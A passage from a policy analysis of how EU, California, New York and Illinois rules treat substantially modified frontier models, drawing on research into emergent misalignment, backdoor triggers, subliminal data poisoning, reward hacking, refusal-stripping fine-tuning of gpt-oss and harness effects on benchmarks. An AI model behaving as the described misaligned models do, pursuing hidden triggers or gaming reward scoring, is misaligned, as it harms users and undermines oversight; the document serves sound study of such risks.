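
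In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He did not single out the fine-tuning rule. The expert group he then appointed agreed with earlier researchers that a single threshold metric was inadequate for governing AI. Its comments concerned which developers and models a law should cover, but the same reasoning applies to modifications.

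SB 53 kept a compute threshold for deciding which models it covers but dropped the one for fine-tuning. It also dropped the definition of a post-training modification, which did not depend on compute and could have been kept. According to the committee's September analysis, legislators amending the bill removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered.

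### Should developers draw the line?

There are good reasons to let developers decide when a model is substantially modified. They know what they changed and which tests are relevant, and they can revise a criterion within weeks when a new technique makes it obsolete. A training-compute threshold would miss changes to tools, scaffolding and inference compute, and a fixed list of substantial modifications would soon be incomplete. The approach also builds on existing practice, since the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Once the criteria are public, researchers and journalists can compare them and criticise companies whose criteria are lax.

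The main objection is that a company chooses the test that applies to its own launch. SB 53 sets no minimum for that test, and a framework need only describe how the company "approaches" each topic. A precise promise is easy to enforce, as with the doubled hacking score, while a promise to consider "all relevant factors" is almost impossible to break. Companies that make clear commitments therefore take on more legal risk than those that don't. Letting companies choose the test also fits poorly with the legislature's finding that reporting should be "standardized, and objective".

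In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the law holds companies to their own commitments but criticises it for lacking verification. Without audits, an outsider can read a company's criterion but usually can't check whether a particular update met it.

The argument for letting developers decide is also weaker in California than in the EU. Under the EU Code, a trigger that is too sensitive can delay an update by a month or more while the developer repeats its assessment. In California, the developer would only have to write a short document, much of which it can copy from the previous one. The legislature could have required a report on every update that adds tools, types of output or more than a small amount of training, without delaying many launches. Developers could still have decided whether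 to run new tests, provided they disclosed the decision. However, frequent reports with little new information could make the important ones harder to notice.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same duty as SB 53 to publish a report on "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" and the same provision on how large developers decide when a report is due. It doesn't define the phrase either.

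New York's act differs from California's in ways that could make "substantially modified" more precise. A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, so a vague criterion would be easier to challenge. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations to implement the act, and could probably use this power to define the term. The office may also consider further reporting requirements, and it must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than every three months. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

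Large developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years, or earlier if there is a "material change" in the information it contains. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so retraining Alder would not count as a material change, but selling the company could.

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same trigger, a new or substantially modified frontier model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the act does not define "substantial". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the maximum penalties match New York's.

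The main addition in the Illinois act is verification. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent third-party safety audits. If a developer's framework specifies when the developer reports on or retests a changed model, an auditor could check its updates against that criterion, which addresses part of the objection to California's law. The auditor would have less to check if the criterion is vague. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

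The similar wording is deliberate. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that lawmakers, at the urging of industry lobbyists, were seeking a "de facto" national standard, and in Davis Wright Tremaine's view the three laws have created one. A developer that releases Alder nationwide will probably want one report that satisfies all three states. A New York regulation defining "substantially modified" could therefore also affect what the developer publishes in California and Illinois, although it would not bind the courts there.

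### Federal law

Under its section 5, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) see a tension between New York's law and the Trump administration's efforts to replace a patchwork of state rules with comprehensive federal legislation. CNHI reported in May 2026 that President Trump had also floated an executive order on reporting by AI developers. An executive order alone would not normally displace a state statute, because preemption generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation made under one.

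If a federal statute preempted the states' transparency rules without replacing them, companies could keep publishing frameworks, but state attorneys general could no longer seek penalties from companies that broke them. If Congress instead copied SB 53, which Americans for Responsible Innovation warned against in November 2025, "substantially modified" would become a federal term. Unless Congress also defined the term or let an agency define it, developers across the country would still be the first to decide what it means.

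## What fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding do to a model

The EU Code and the laws in California, New York and Illinois leave developers to judge how far an update has changed a model. Researchers can measure this by running the same tests on a model before and after a modification, or on one model inside two different pieces of software. In some of these experiments, a tiny amount of training altered a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training, while in others expensive training barely raised the scores.

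The tests measure either capabilities, such as how many hacking exercises a model solves, or propensities, such as whether it stays honest when a user presses it to lie. A change in one doesn't always come with a change in the other.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks. In every example, the user asked for help with code and the answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

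Its behaviour also changed outside programming. It sometimes answered harmless questions by claiming that AI should enslave humans or by giving dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they conflicted with what its developers and users would want. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

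Betley and colleagues also ran controls to find the cause. Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, such as for a security class. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the result. They suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the examples, in which an assistant quietly harms the person it is supposed to help.

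The fine-tuned models typically still refused explicit harmful requests. By contrast, models that the researchers had trained to comply with such requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. A developer that checked only whether its updated model still refuses dangerous requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

The format of a test also affects its results. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the format of a Python program, the rate of misaligned answers rose in every model trained on insecure code, including models that had shown no effect in ordinary conversation. They also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. If Alder had a similar fault, ordinary chat questions might not reveal it, even though customers would encounter it when they used Alder for programming.

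Other researchers have produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Most of these datasets are at least partly synthetic. When one group used incorrect answers written by people, the model became broadly misaligned but tended to become incoherent, which would make the fault easier to notice.

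Inspecting the training data may not be enough to prevent fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Fine-tuning a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, although a reviewer who read them would have seen only harmless numbers. This matters for developers because they often train on text that another model has generated.

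Researchers deliberately filled most of these datasets with bad examples, and a frontier developer is unlikely to train its flagship model on thousands of examples of sabotage. Reinforcement learning is closer to an ordinary update. A model that learns programming from automatic scores may find ways to earn a high score without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on such behaviour led to emergent misalignment. Alder's reinforcement learning on programming tasks would carry this risk if its scoring software had loopholes.

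### Replications and limits

The 20% figure for GPT-4o probably overstates how often such a model misbehaves. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original eight questions were chosen after the fact because they produced interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that the original researchers had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein built a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including deception, power-seeking and violence. In one sentence, someone has betrayed the narrator. A version of the model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while a version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 10. A second AI model also scored a sample of the answers,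 and the two sets of scores agreed only moderately.

They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then repeated the training on 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of the insecure code, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned in both training runs. DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell by an average of 3.7 points relative to its control. A few others showed the effect in one run but not the other, and one small model moved about a point in the opposite direction.

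The comparison with secure code suits the scientific question, but a developer deciding about an update should compare the new version with the one it released before. Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken a model's alignment somewhat. The comparison with secure code leaves out that loss, but users of the updated model would experience it too.

The content of the training data made a large difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly more misaligned. This is partly because advice that endangers patients is already similar to the harmful behaviour that the test sentences measure. But seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate benchmark of common falsehoods, which this similarity explains less well.

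Researchers disagree about whether developers can avoid the effect by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its control. In five of seven cases, that copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task. They had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they instead reduced its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the coding skill.

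Betley and colleagues had concluded from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model that early stopping was unlikely to be a simple remedy, because the model's skill at the task kept improving after misalignment appeared. The two teams used different models and tests, so both results could be right. Schreiber and Goldstein's criterion could also miss a modest amount of misalignment, because a copy passes if its difference from the control is not statistically significant. Under adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. Early stopping also failed for medical advice, where misalignment appeared well before the model had learned most of the task.

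Small features of the training data can also change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples first seemed to reverse misalignment, but the researchers later found that this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With examples of similar length, they could push models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour through repeated training. The paper describes the effect as more brittle than earlier work implied.

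By contrast, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because many teams have produced the effect but its strength depends on the dataset, the model and the questions. The rate in one experiment is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

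*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) of three mitigations that developers use in production. The mitigations reduced misaligned answers, but some misalignment still appeared in particular contexts, including after harmless prompts.

A developer may be able to predict part of the effect before training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a prompt, before any narrow fine-tuning. These activations helped to predict the model's scores on individual questions afterwards. This could help a developer choose which questions to test most thoroughly, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers who fine-tune through an API do not have.

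Together, the experiments justify a broad behavioural test after almost any change to a model's parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein needed only 720 short answers per model, which a developer can generate and score in very little time. The experiments don't justify a full assessment after every small fine-tuning job, since insecure-code training had no consistent effect on most of the open models.

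### Worst-case fine-tuning of an open model

Williams and colleagues note that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards at very little cost. Whether it can give a model new dangerous abilities is a separate question.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download, it tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using its own reinforcement learning methods (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers had in mind an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

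The modified model improved substantially on many biology benchmarks. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The released model probably already had much of the knowledge tested, but its refusals hid it. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, which refusals affect much less, the modified model still fell short of human experts despite extra training on that skill.

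The researchers also compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a model OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four external tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models performed about the same.

The hacking results changed much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting a security flaw. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where an attacker must complete a long chain of steps, neither the original nor the modified model succeeded without hints.

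Several things explain the difference between the two fields. The original model had never refused the hacking exercises, so training could not help by removing refusals. A web browser accounted for part of the gain in biology but was of little use in hacking. Even after training with one, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found helpful information in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning on general skills before this experiment, so further training on hacking had less left to improve.

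OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. This finding calls for caution because OpenAI was assessing its own product shortly before launch, but the company also had better tools for the job than almost any attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what was possible. Their scaffolding was simple, their datasets were fairly small, and the hacking data contained no real-world flaws that were still unknown to the software's makers.

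The study doesn't show that fine-tuning is harmless in general, because gpt-oss was so far below OpenAI's threshold for hacking that a gain of a few points didn't change the conclusion. Alder, which scored 13% on its hacking exercises against a threshold of 20%, would have much less room for such a gain. The study also supports testing widely at the start, because testing a version that doesn't refuse and has a browser already reveals much of what a later modification could bring out.

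### The same parameters in different software

Scaffolding can change a model's results more than a new training run does. The clearest figures come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games whose rules players must discover by playing. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed the harness, the software that connects a model to the benchmark's games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game grew too long. OpenAI built its own version that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, a method it calls compaction. On the public set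 of games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but in September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found an even larger gap with GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores in two harnesses at six reasoning settings. In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. Its runs also cost less at every setting, roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness.

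| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in each harness, and they are not directly comparable. They come from different effort settings, but this matters little because the gap is still 36 points at maximum effort. More importantly, the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so it is suitable for comparing models. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its own developer designed for it.

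Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but part of the apparent gap came from the harness.

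For a risk assessment, the gap between harnesses matters more than the gap between models. A developer that tested Astra only in the Standard harness would have recorded at best 63% for a model that could reach almost 100% with two memory features turned on. Skill at puzzle games is not a dangerous capability, and these results don't show that hacking scores would rise by the same amount. But long attacks on computer networks also require a model to remember what it has tried, so an evaluator has good reason to check whether the memory features raise hacking scores too.

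Tools can have similarly uneven effects. ARC Prize also let Astra play in a harness with a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could run its own code. Astra wrote separate programs to navigate a maze, fight and predict the movements of patrols, and it used another program to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox. A developer that lets a model run code therefore also lets it make more tools, so an assessment that considers only the tools on the developer's list will be incomplete.

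A browser helped gpt-oss in biology but hardly at all in hacking. A tool's effect depends on whether it supplies something the model needed but lacked. Gpt-oss mostly failed at hacking because it managed long tasks badly, and a browser does not fix that.

The text in a prompt alone can alter a model's propensities. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Afonin and colleagues (2025), who put examples of bad medical or security advice into the prompt and got misaligned answers in 2% to 17% of cases. Insecure code in the prompt had no such effect. A company that writes long prompts full of examples could therefore change how a model behaves without changing its parameters, tools or compute allowance.

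### More computation per answer

The effect of more inference compute depended on the harness. In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, although it did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference because Astra was already close to the top of the scale. An evaluator who varied the effort in only one harness could have concluded that extra compute helps a lot or that it hardly helps, depending on which harness they used.

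Meta tested a similar change in June 2026. Its Muse Spark Contemplating builds on Muse Spark by coordinating several agents (copies of a model working on a task) and allowing much more inference compute. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the two versions on tests related to catastrophic risk.

| Test | Muse Spark | Contemplating | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
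| Molecular biology | 54.4 | 52.0 | −2.4 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 49.7 | 51.9 | +2.2 |
| Work with human pathogens | 55.7 | 60.9 | +5.2 |
| Laboratory protocols | 87.3 | 93.7 | +6.4 |
| Knowledge relevant to cyberattacks | 89.8 | 91.1 | +1.3 |
| Refusal of risky biology requests | 98.0 | 95.4 | −2.6 |
| Refusal of severe cyber misuse | 99.6 | 98.7 | −0.9 |
| Honesty under pressure | 89.1 | 82.5 | −6.6 |

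Most of the changes are small, and some may be noise. Meta concluded that the new version had no qualitatively new risks and kept the same risk rating. The largest single change was in honesty, a propensity, which got worse. Meta considers the result acceptable but says honesty warrants monitoring.

An unchanged rating is weaker evidence than unchanged scores. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark was already "high risk" in chemistry and biology without safeguards, so a version with somewhat better scores gets the same rating. Meta also chose tests that suit a chat service without tools for users. It did not repeat the tests in which Muse Spark carries out cyberattacks step by step, and instead assumed that the new version was about as good at this as the earlier model. That is reasonable for a chat service, but Meta would need to test the assumption if it gave users of the new version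 a command line.

OpenAI's worst-case study found little benefit from extra computation. In biology, Wallace and colleagues had several copies of the modified gpt-oss answer each question and took the most common answer, but this didn't improve scores. In hacking, they had the model propose several next steps and choose the best one, which raised scores by only a few points.

Wallace and colleagues also examined repeated attempts, which help less than they would if each attempt were independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill keeps failing in the same way. From their measured scores, they estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws on their own computers could make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live system probably couldn't, because hundreds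 of failures would attract attention.

A developer that raises its compute limit should consider which tasks let a model fail many times without serious consequences. Extra attempts matter most on those tasks, and a single overall score does not show how the effect differs between tasks.

### How well compute predicts the effect

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for capability because of scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's training resources and its performance. This relationship is well established for pre-training, and Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, tried to extend it to later changes. They estimated that fine-tuning improves a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute.

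For Alder, 14.4% would be about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a lot of compute for a 2% gain. But this is an average for general performance in older models. Pistillo and Villalobos also show families of models in which fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original compute and still had a marked effect on narrow tasks, such as mathematics. A narrow improvement in virology would matter more to an assessor than a general improvement of 2%.

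Emergent misalignment is a more extreme case. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model once on 5,400 coding examples. If an example had about 500 tokens, the Commission's approximation gives the following upper estimate for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters:

6 × (6.71 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^6) ≈ 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP

The true figure is lower, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. At the speed the Commission assumes, one H100 processor would need about six hours. If processor time costs $2 an hour, the attacker OpenAI imagined could buy about 9 × 10^23 FLOP with $1 million, roughly 80,000 times as much.

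| Change | Training compute | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 | At most about 10^19 FLOP | Alignment 3.7 points worse on a 10-point scale |
| Hacking practice, gpt-oss | Budget for about 10^24 FLOP or more | Professional challenges: within the margin of error |
| General fine-tuning, older models | 14.4% of the original | About 2% better |
| Preserved reasoning and compaction, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | None | From 62.7% to 98.6% |

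These rows measure different things on different scales, so they can't show how much risk a given amount of compute adds. But they show that ranking the changes by compute gives a very different order from ranking them by effect.

The size of the original model may be a better warning sign than the size of the modification. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's number of parameters and how misaligned it became after training on insecure code, and 0.90 for medical advice. The first figure depends mostly on the few models above 200 billion parameters, so it is less certain than it looks. If the pattern holds, though, a small amount of bad data changes the largest models most, which adds to the case against a threshold set as a share of the original compute.

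Inference compute further complicates the use of training compute as a proxy. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model given 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can often match one trained with about 100 times as much compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 2 × 10^26 if given enough inference compute, although only the second would exceed the EU threshold for presumed systemic risk. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure this trade-off. Extra inference compute brought little improvement in the gpt-oss results, which suggests that the trade-off doesn't apply to every task.

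Compute is probably most useful for judging very large training runs. Alder's first round of reinforcement learning, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, used about 20 times the compute that OpenAI's imagined attacker could buy with a million dollars, so the gpt-oss results give Alder's developer little reason to expect that such a run will change nothing. A developer planning a run that large can reasonably schedule a full assessment based on compute alone. But low or zero compute is not a good reason to skip testing, because training on a few thousand examples or changing how the software stores a model's reasoning can make earlier results unreliable.

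## Comparing the changed model with the last one assessed

Since compute is a poor guide to how much an update has changed a model, a developer has to test the changed model against one it has already assessed. Under Appendix 2 of the European Commission's Code, a signatory chooses a "safe reference model" and checks whether the changed model adds any material risk. If it doesn't, the changed model counts as "similarly safe or safer", and the signatory can skip some of the work.

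The signatory makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. For example, if further training on legal translation also made Alder a more persuasive writer, the new version might be similarly safe with respect to biological weapons and cyber offence but not harmful manipulation.

### Which model can serve as the reference

A reference model must meet three requirements:

- It was on the market before the Commission published the chapter on 10 July 2025, or it has been through a full assessment that found its systemic risks acceptable and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
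- The signatory has sufficient visibility into its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The date rule lets a model serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. A statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. Each could qualify as a reference if nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable.

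The rule mainly helps companies releasing a model no stronger than one they already sold in mid-2025, such as a small, cheap version of an older flagship. The Code presumes visibility only for a signatory's own models and for those on which it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the parameters. OpenAI's competitors therefore can't normally use o3 as their reference. Downloading an open model's parameters isn't enough for the presumption either, because the developer may have kept its training data and test results private. A company could still argue that it knows enough about another developer's model, but it would have to leave a wider safety margin for what it doesn't know.

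For these comparisons, the Code's glossary defines "model" as a single version. A version from June 2025 qualifies by date, but a retrained version from October 2025 does not. The Commission, however, treats both as the same model for the August 2027 deadline.

### The conditions for "similarly safe or safer"

The changed model must then meet three conditions:

1. **No new scenario.** After identifying the model's risks again, the signatory foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
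2. **No higher scores.** On relevant, light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, the model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error". The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. **No known difference that matters.** The signatory knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to believe that the risk has materially increased.

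Alder with a command line fails the first condition for cyber offence, whatever its scores, because it can carry out an attack itself.

The benchmarks can be small, but the signatory must still run them to the standard of a full assessment, so the quick tests at its trigger points are not enough on their own to justify the label.

The exception for minor gains is needed because scores fluctuate. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks on two equally capable versions, and each score is independently as likely to rise as to fall. The chance that at least one rises is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. Almost no model would qualify without the exception, but applying it requires the developer to decide which gains are harmless.

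The wording of the benchmark condition suits capabilities better than propensities, because a lower score is reassuring on a hacking test but worrying on an honesty test. Read literally, the condition would count the drop in honesty in Meta's Muse Spark Contemplating as "safer". That would defeat the Code's purpose, so a developer should reverse the comparison for tests where a lower score is worse.

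The last condition covers only *known* differences, so a developer could benefit from not testing for others. A developer that fine-tuned Alder on a narrow task and then ran only hacking and biology tests might know of no change in the model's propensities. But the published experiments on emergent misalignment arguably give the developer reasonable grounds to suspect a change, at least if the training data contained bad examples.

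### What the label excuses

| What the signatory may skip | When |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluators in a full assessment | For each risk to which the label applies |
| Free access for external evaluators after release | For each risk to which the label applies |
| The six-monthly update of the Model Report | If the label applies to every identified risk |
| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
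| Publishing a summary of the Framework | If all of the signatory's models are similarly safe or safer |

The signatory must still write a Model Report for a new model, and the report must justify both the choice of reference model and the use of the label. The signatory must also keep monitoring the model and reporting serious incidents. The label doesn't formally exempt it from Measure 7.6, but a signatory that can show a change adds no material risk can usually also show that its original justification still holds.

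METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an independent reading of these rules. METR, which evaluates frontier models, wrote it as a template that any company may copy, and cautions that it may not fully adhere to the Code. Under the template, a company may run lighter evaluations of a similarly safe model, just to confirm that the model remains within established bounds. The Code doesn't expressly excuse signatories from their own evaluations, but METR's reading is defensible because the Code lets them reuse earlier work that is still appropriate and refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process.

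A changed model can fail the comparison with its predecessor without requiring an update to the Model Report. If further training raises Alder's hacking score from 5% to 9%, the new version is probably not similarly safe for cyber offence. But 9% is below the report's limit of 12%, so on the narrow reading of Measure 7.6, the justification for accepting the risk may still hold. This is because the comparison measures only how much the risk has changed, and whether the risk is acceptable depends on the risk tiers.

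Under METR's template, a company commits to a full assessment whenever the model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances change materially, with no exception for changes that leave the justification intact. This resembles the broad reading of Measure 7.6. An earlier version, based on the Code's third draft, was closer to the narrow reading. It let a company that made minor modifications to an assessed model skip some or all of the process if the reasons for accepting the original's risk "clearly apply" to the new one. It also allowed a partial reassessment after changes in how people used the model or in the software around it. Neither version settles which changes are material under the Code, because a company can promise more than the Code requires and the third draft never took effect.

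### A test score that moves from 50% to 60%

Suppose the developer's biology benchmark has 40 tasks. The reference version of Alder solved 20 of them (50%) and the updated version solved 24 (60%). Some or all of that increase could be chance.

If the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks the developer could have chosen, the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between the two scores) is:

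√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.11

The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either side of the measured gain, or 10 ± 22 points. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 32 points, including no change.

This test would miss a real 10-point gain about 85% of the time, so a developer could wrongly treat the two versions as equal because the change is "not statistically significant". To detect such a gain 80% of the time, the developer would need about 390 tasks.

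The Code doesn't support the developer's conclusion either. It requires the scores to be equal within a *negligible* margin of error, and 22 points is not negligible. The signatory has to justify using the label, so it can't rely on an inconclusive result. The developer needs to show that the update has not produced a gain large enough to matter. This test can't rule out a 15-point gain, so it isn't enough if a gain of that size would matter. Ruling out a gain of more than 3 points could take about 3,400 tasks, which is too many for a light-weight benchmark.

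The developer can learn more with less effort by checking which results changed, since both versions attempted the same 40 tasks. If the update gained four tasks and lost none, two equally good versions would produce a result that one-sided one time in eight. If it gained eight and lost four, they would produce at least as large an imbalance about 39% of the time. The first pattern is stronger evidence of a real gain, though still not conclusive. The developer should also read the records of the new successes, because gains on tasks that require planning a long experiment matter more than gains on tasks that require recalling a fact.

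The developer can also run each task ten times. This would reduce the uncertainty from about 22 points to at most 7, so a gain of 10 points would exceed it. However, more attempts only measure Alder's ability on those 40 tasks more precisely, and don't show how well it would do on tasks the developer left out.

The Code's standard for evaluations covers these problems with examples of good practice, such as large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power (the chance of detecting a real effect), and repeated runs under different conditions. If the result is still unclear after such checks, the developer can test more deeply in biology without repeating the whole assessment. METR's template likewise moves from automated screening to more intensive tests if the results cause concern.

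### Five negligible gains

Now suppose the developer has a better benchmark, with 1,000 tasks and a margin of error of about 4 points for a comparison. The developer releases five updates, and each raises the score by 3 points.

| Version | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed version | 50% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 53% | +3 | +3 |
| Update 2 | 56% | +3 | +6 |
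| Update 3 | 59% | +3 | +9 |
| Update 4 | 62% | +3 | +12 |
| Update 5 | 65% | +3 | +15 |

On the same benchmark, a developer that compares each update with the previous one never finds a significant gain, while a developer that compares each update with the assessed version finds one at the second update. By the fifth update, the gain over the assessed version is almost four times the margin of error.

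Whether the Code permits the first approach depends on which versions can serve as references. The Code would rule out most small updates, because a version released without its own full assessment can be a reference only if it predates the chapter. It is less clear whether an update qualifies if it went through the full process but used the label to skip the external evaluators. Its developer could argue that it can be the reference for the next update because it completed everything the Code required of it. The definition of "model" as a single version might appear to support this argument, since it doesn't tie the comparison to the first version in the series.

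The rule on lost references suggests the opposite. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for the model that relied on it. This implies that a model with the label has not completed the full process and so can't be a reference. A chain would also defeat the purpose of the label. With a chain, a flagship model could improve for years without external evaluation, because the label excuses the six-monthly update. A developer that knows about a 15-point gain also has a reasonable ground to believe that the risk has increased, even if the last step was small.

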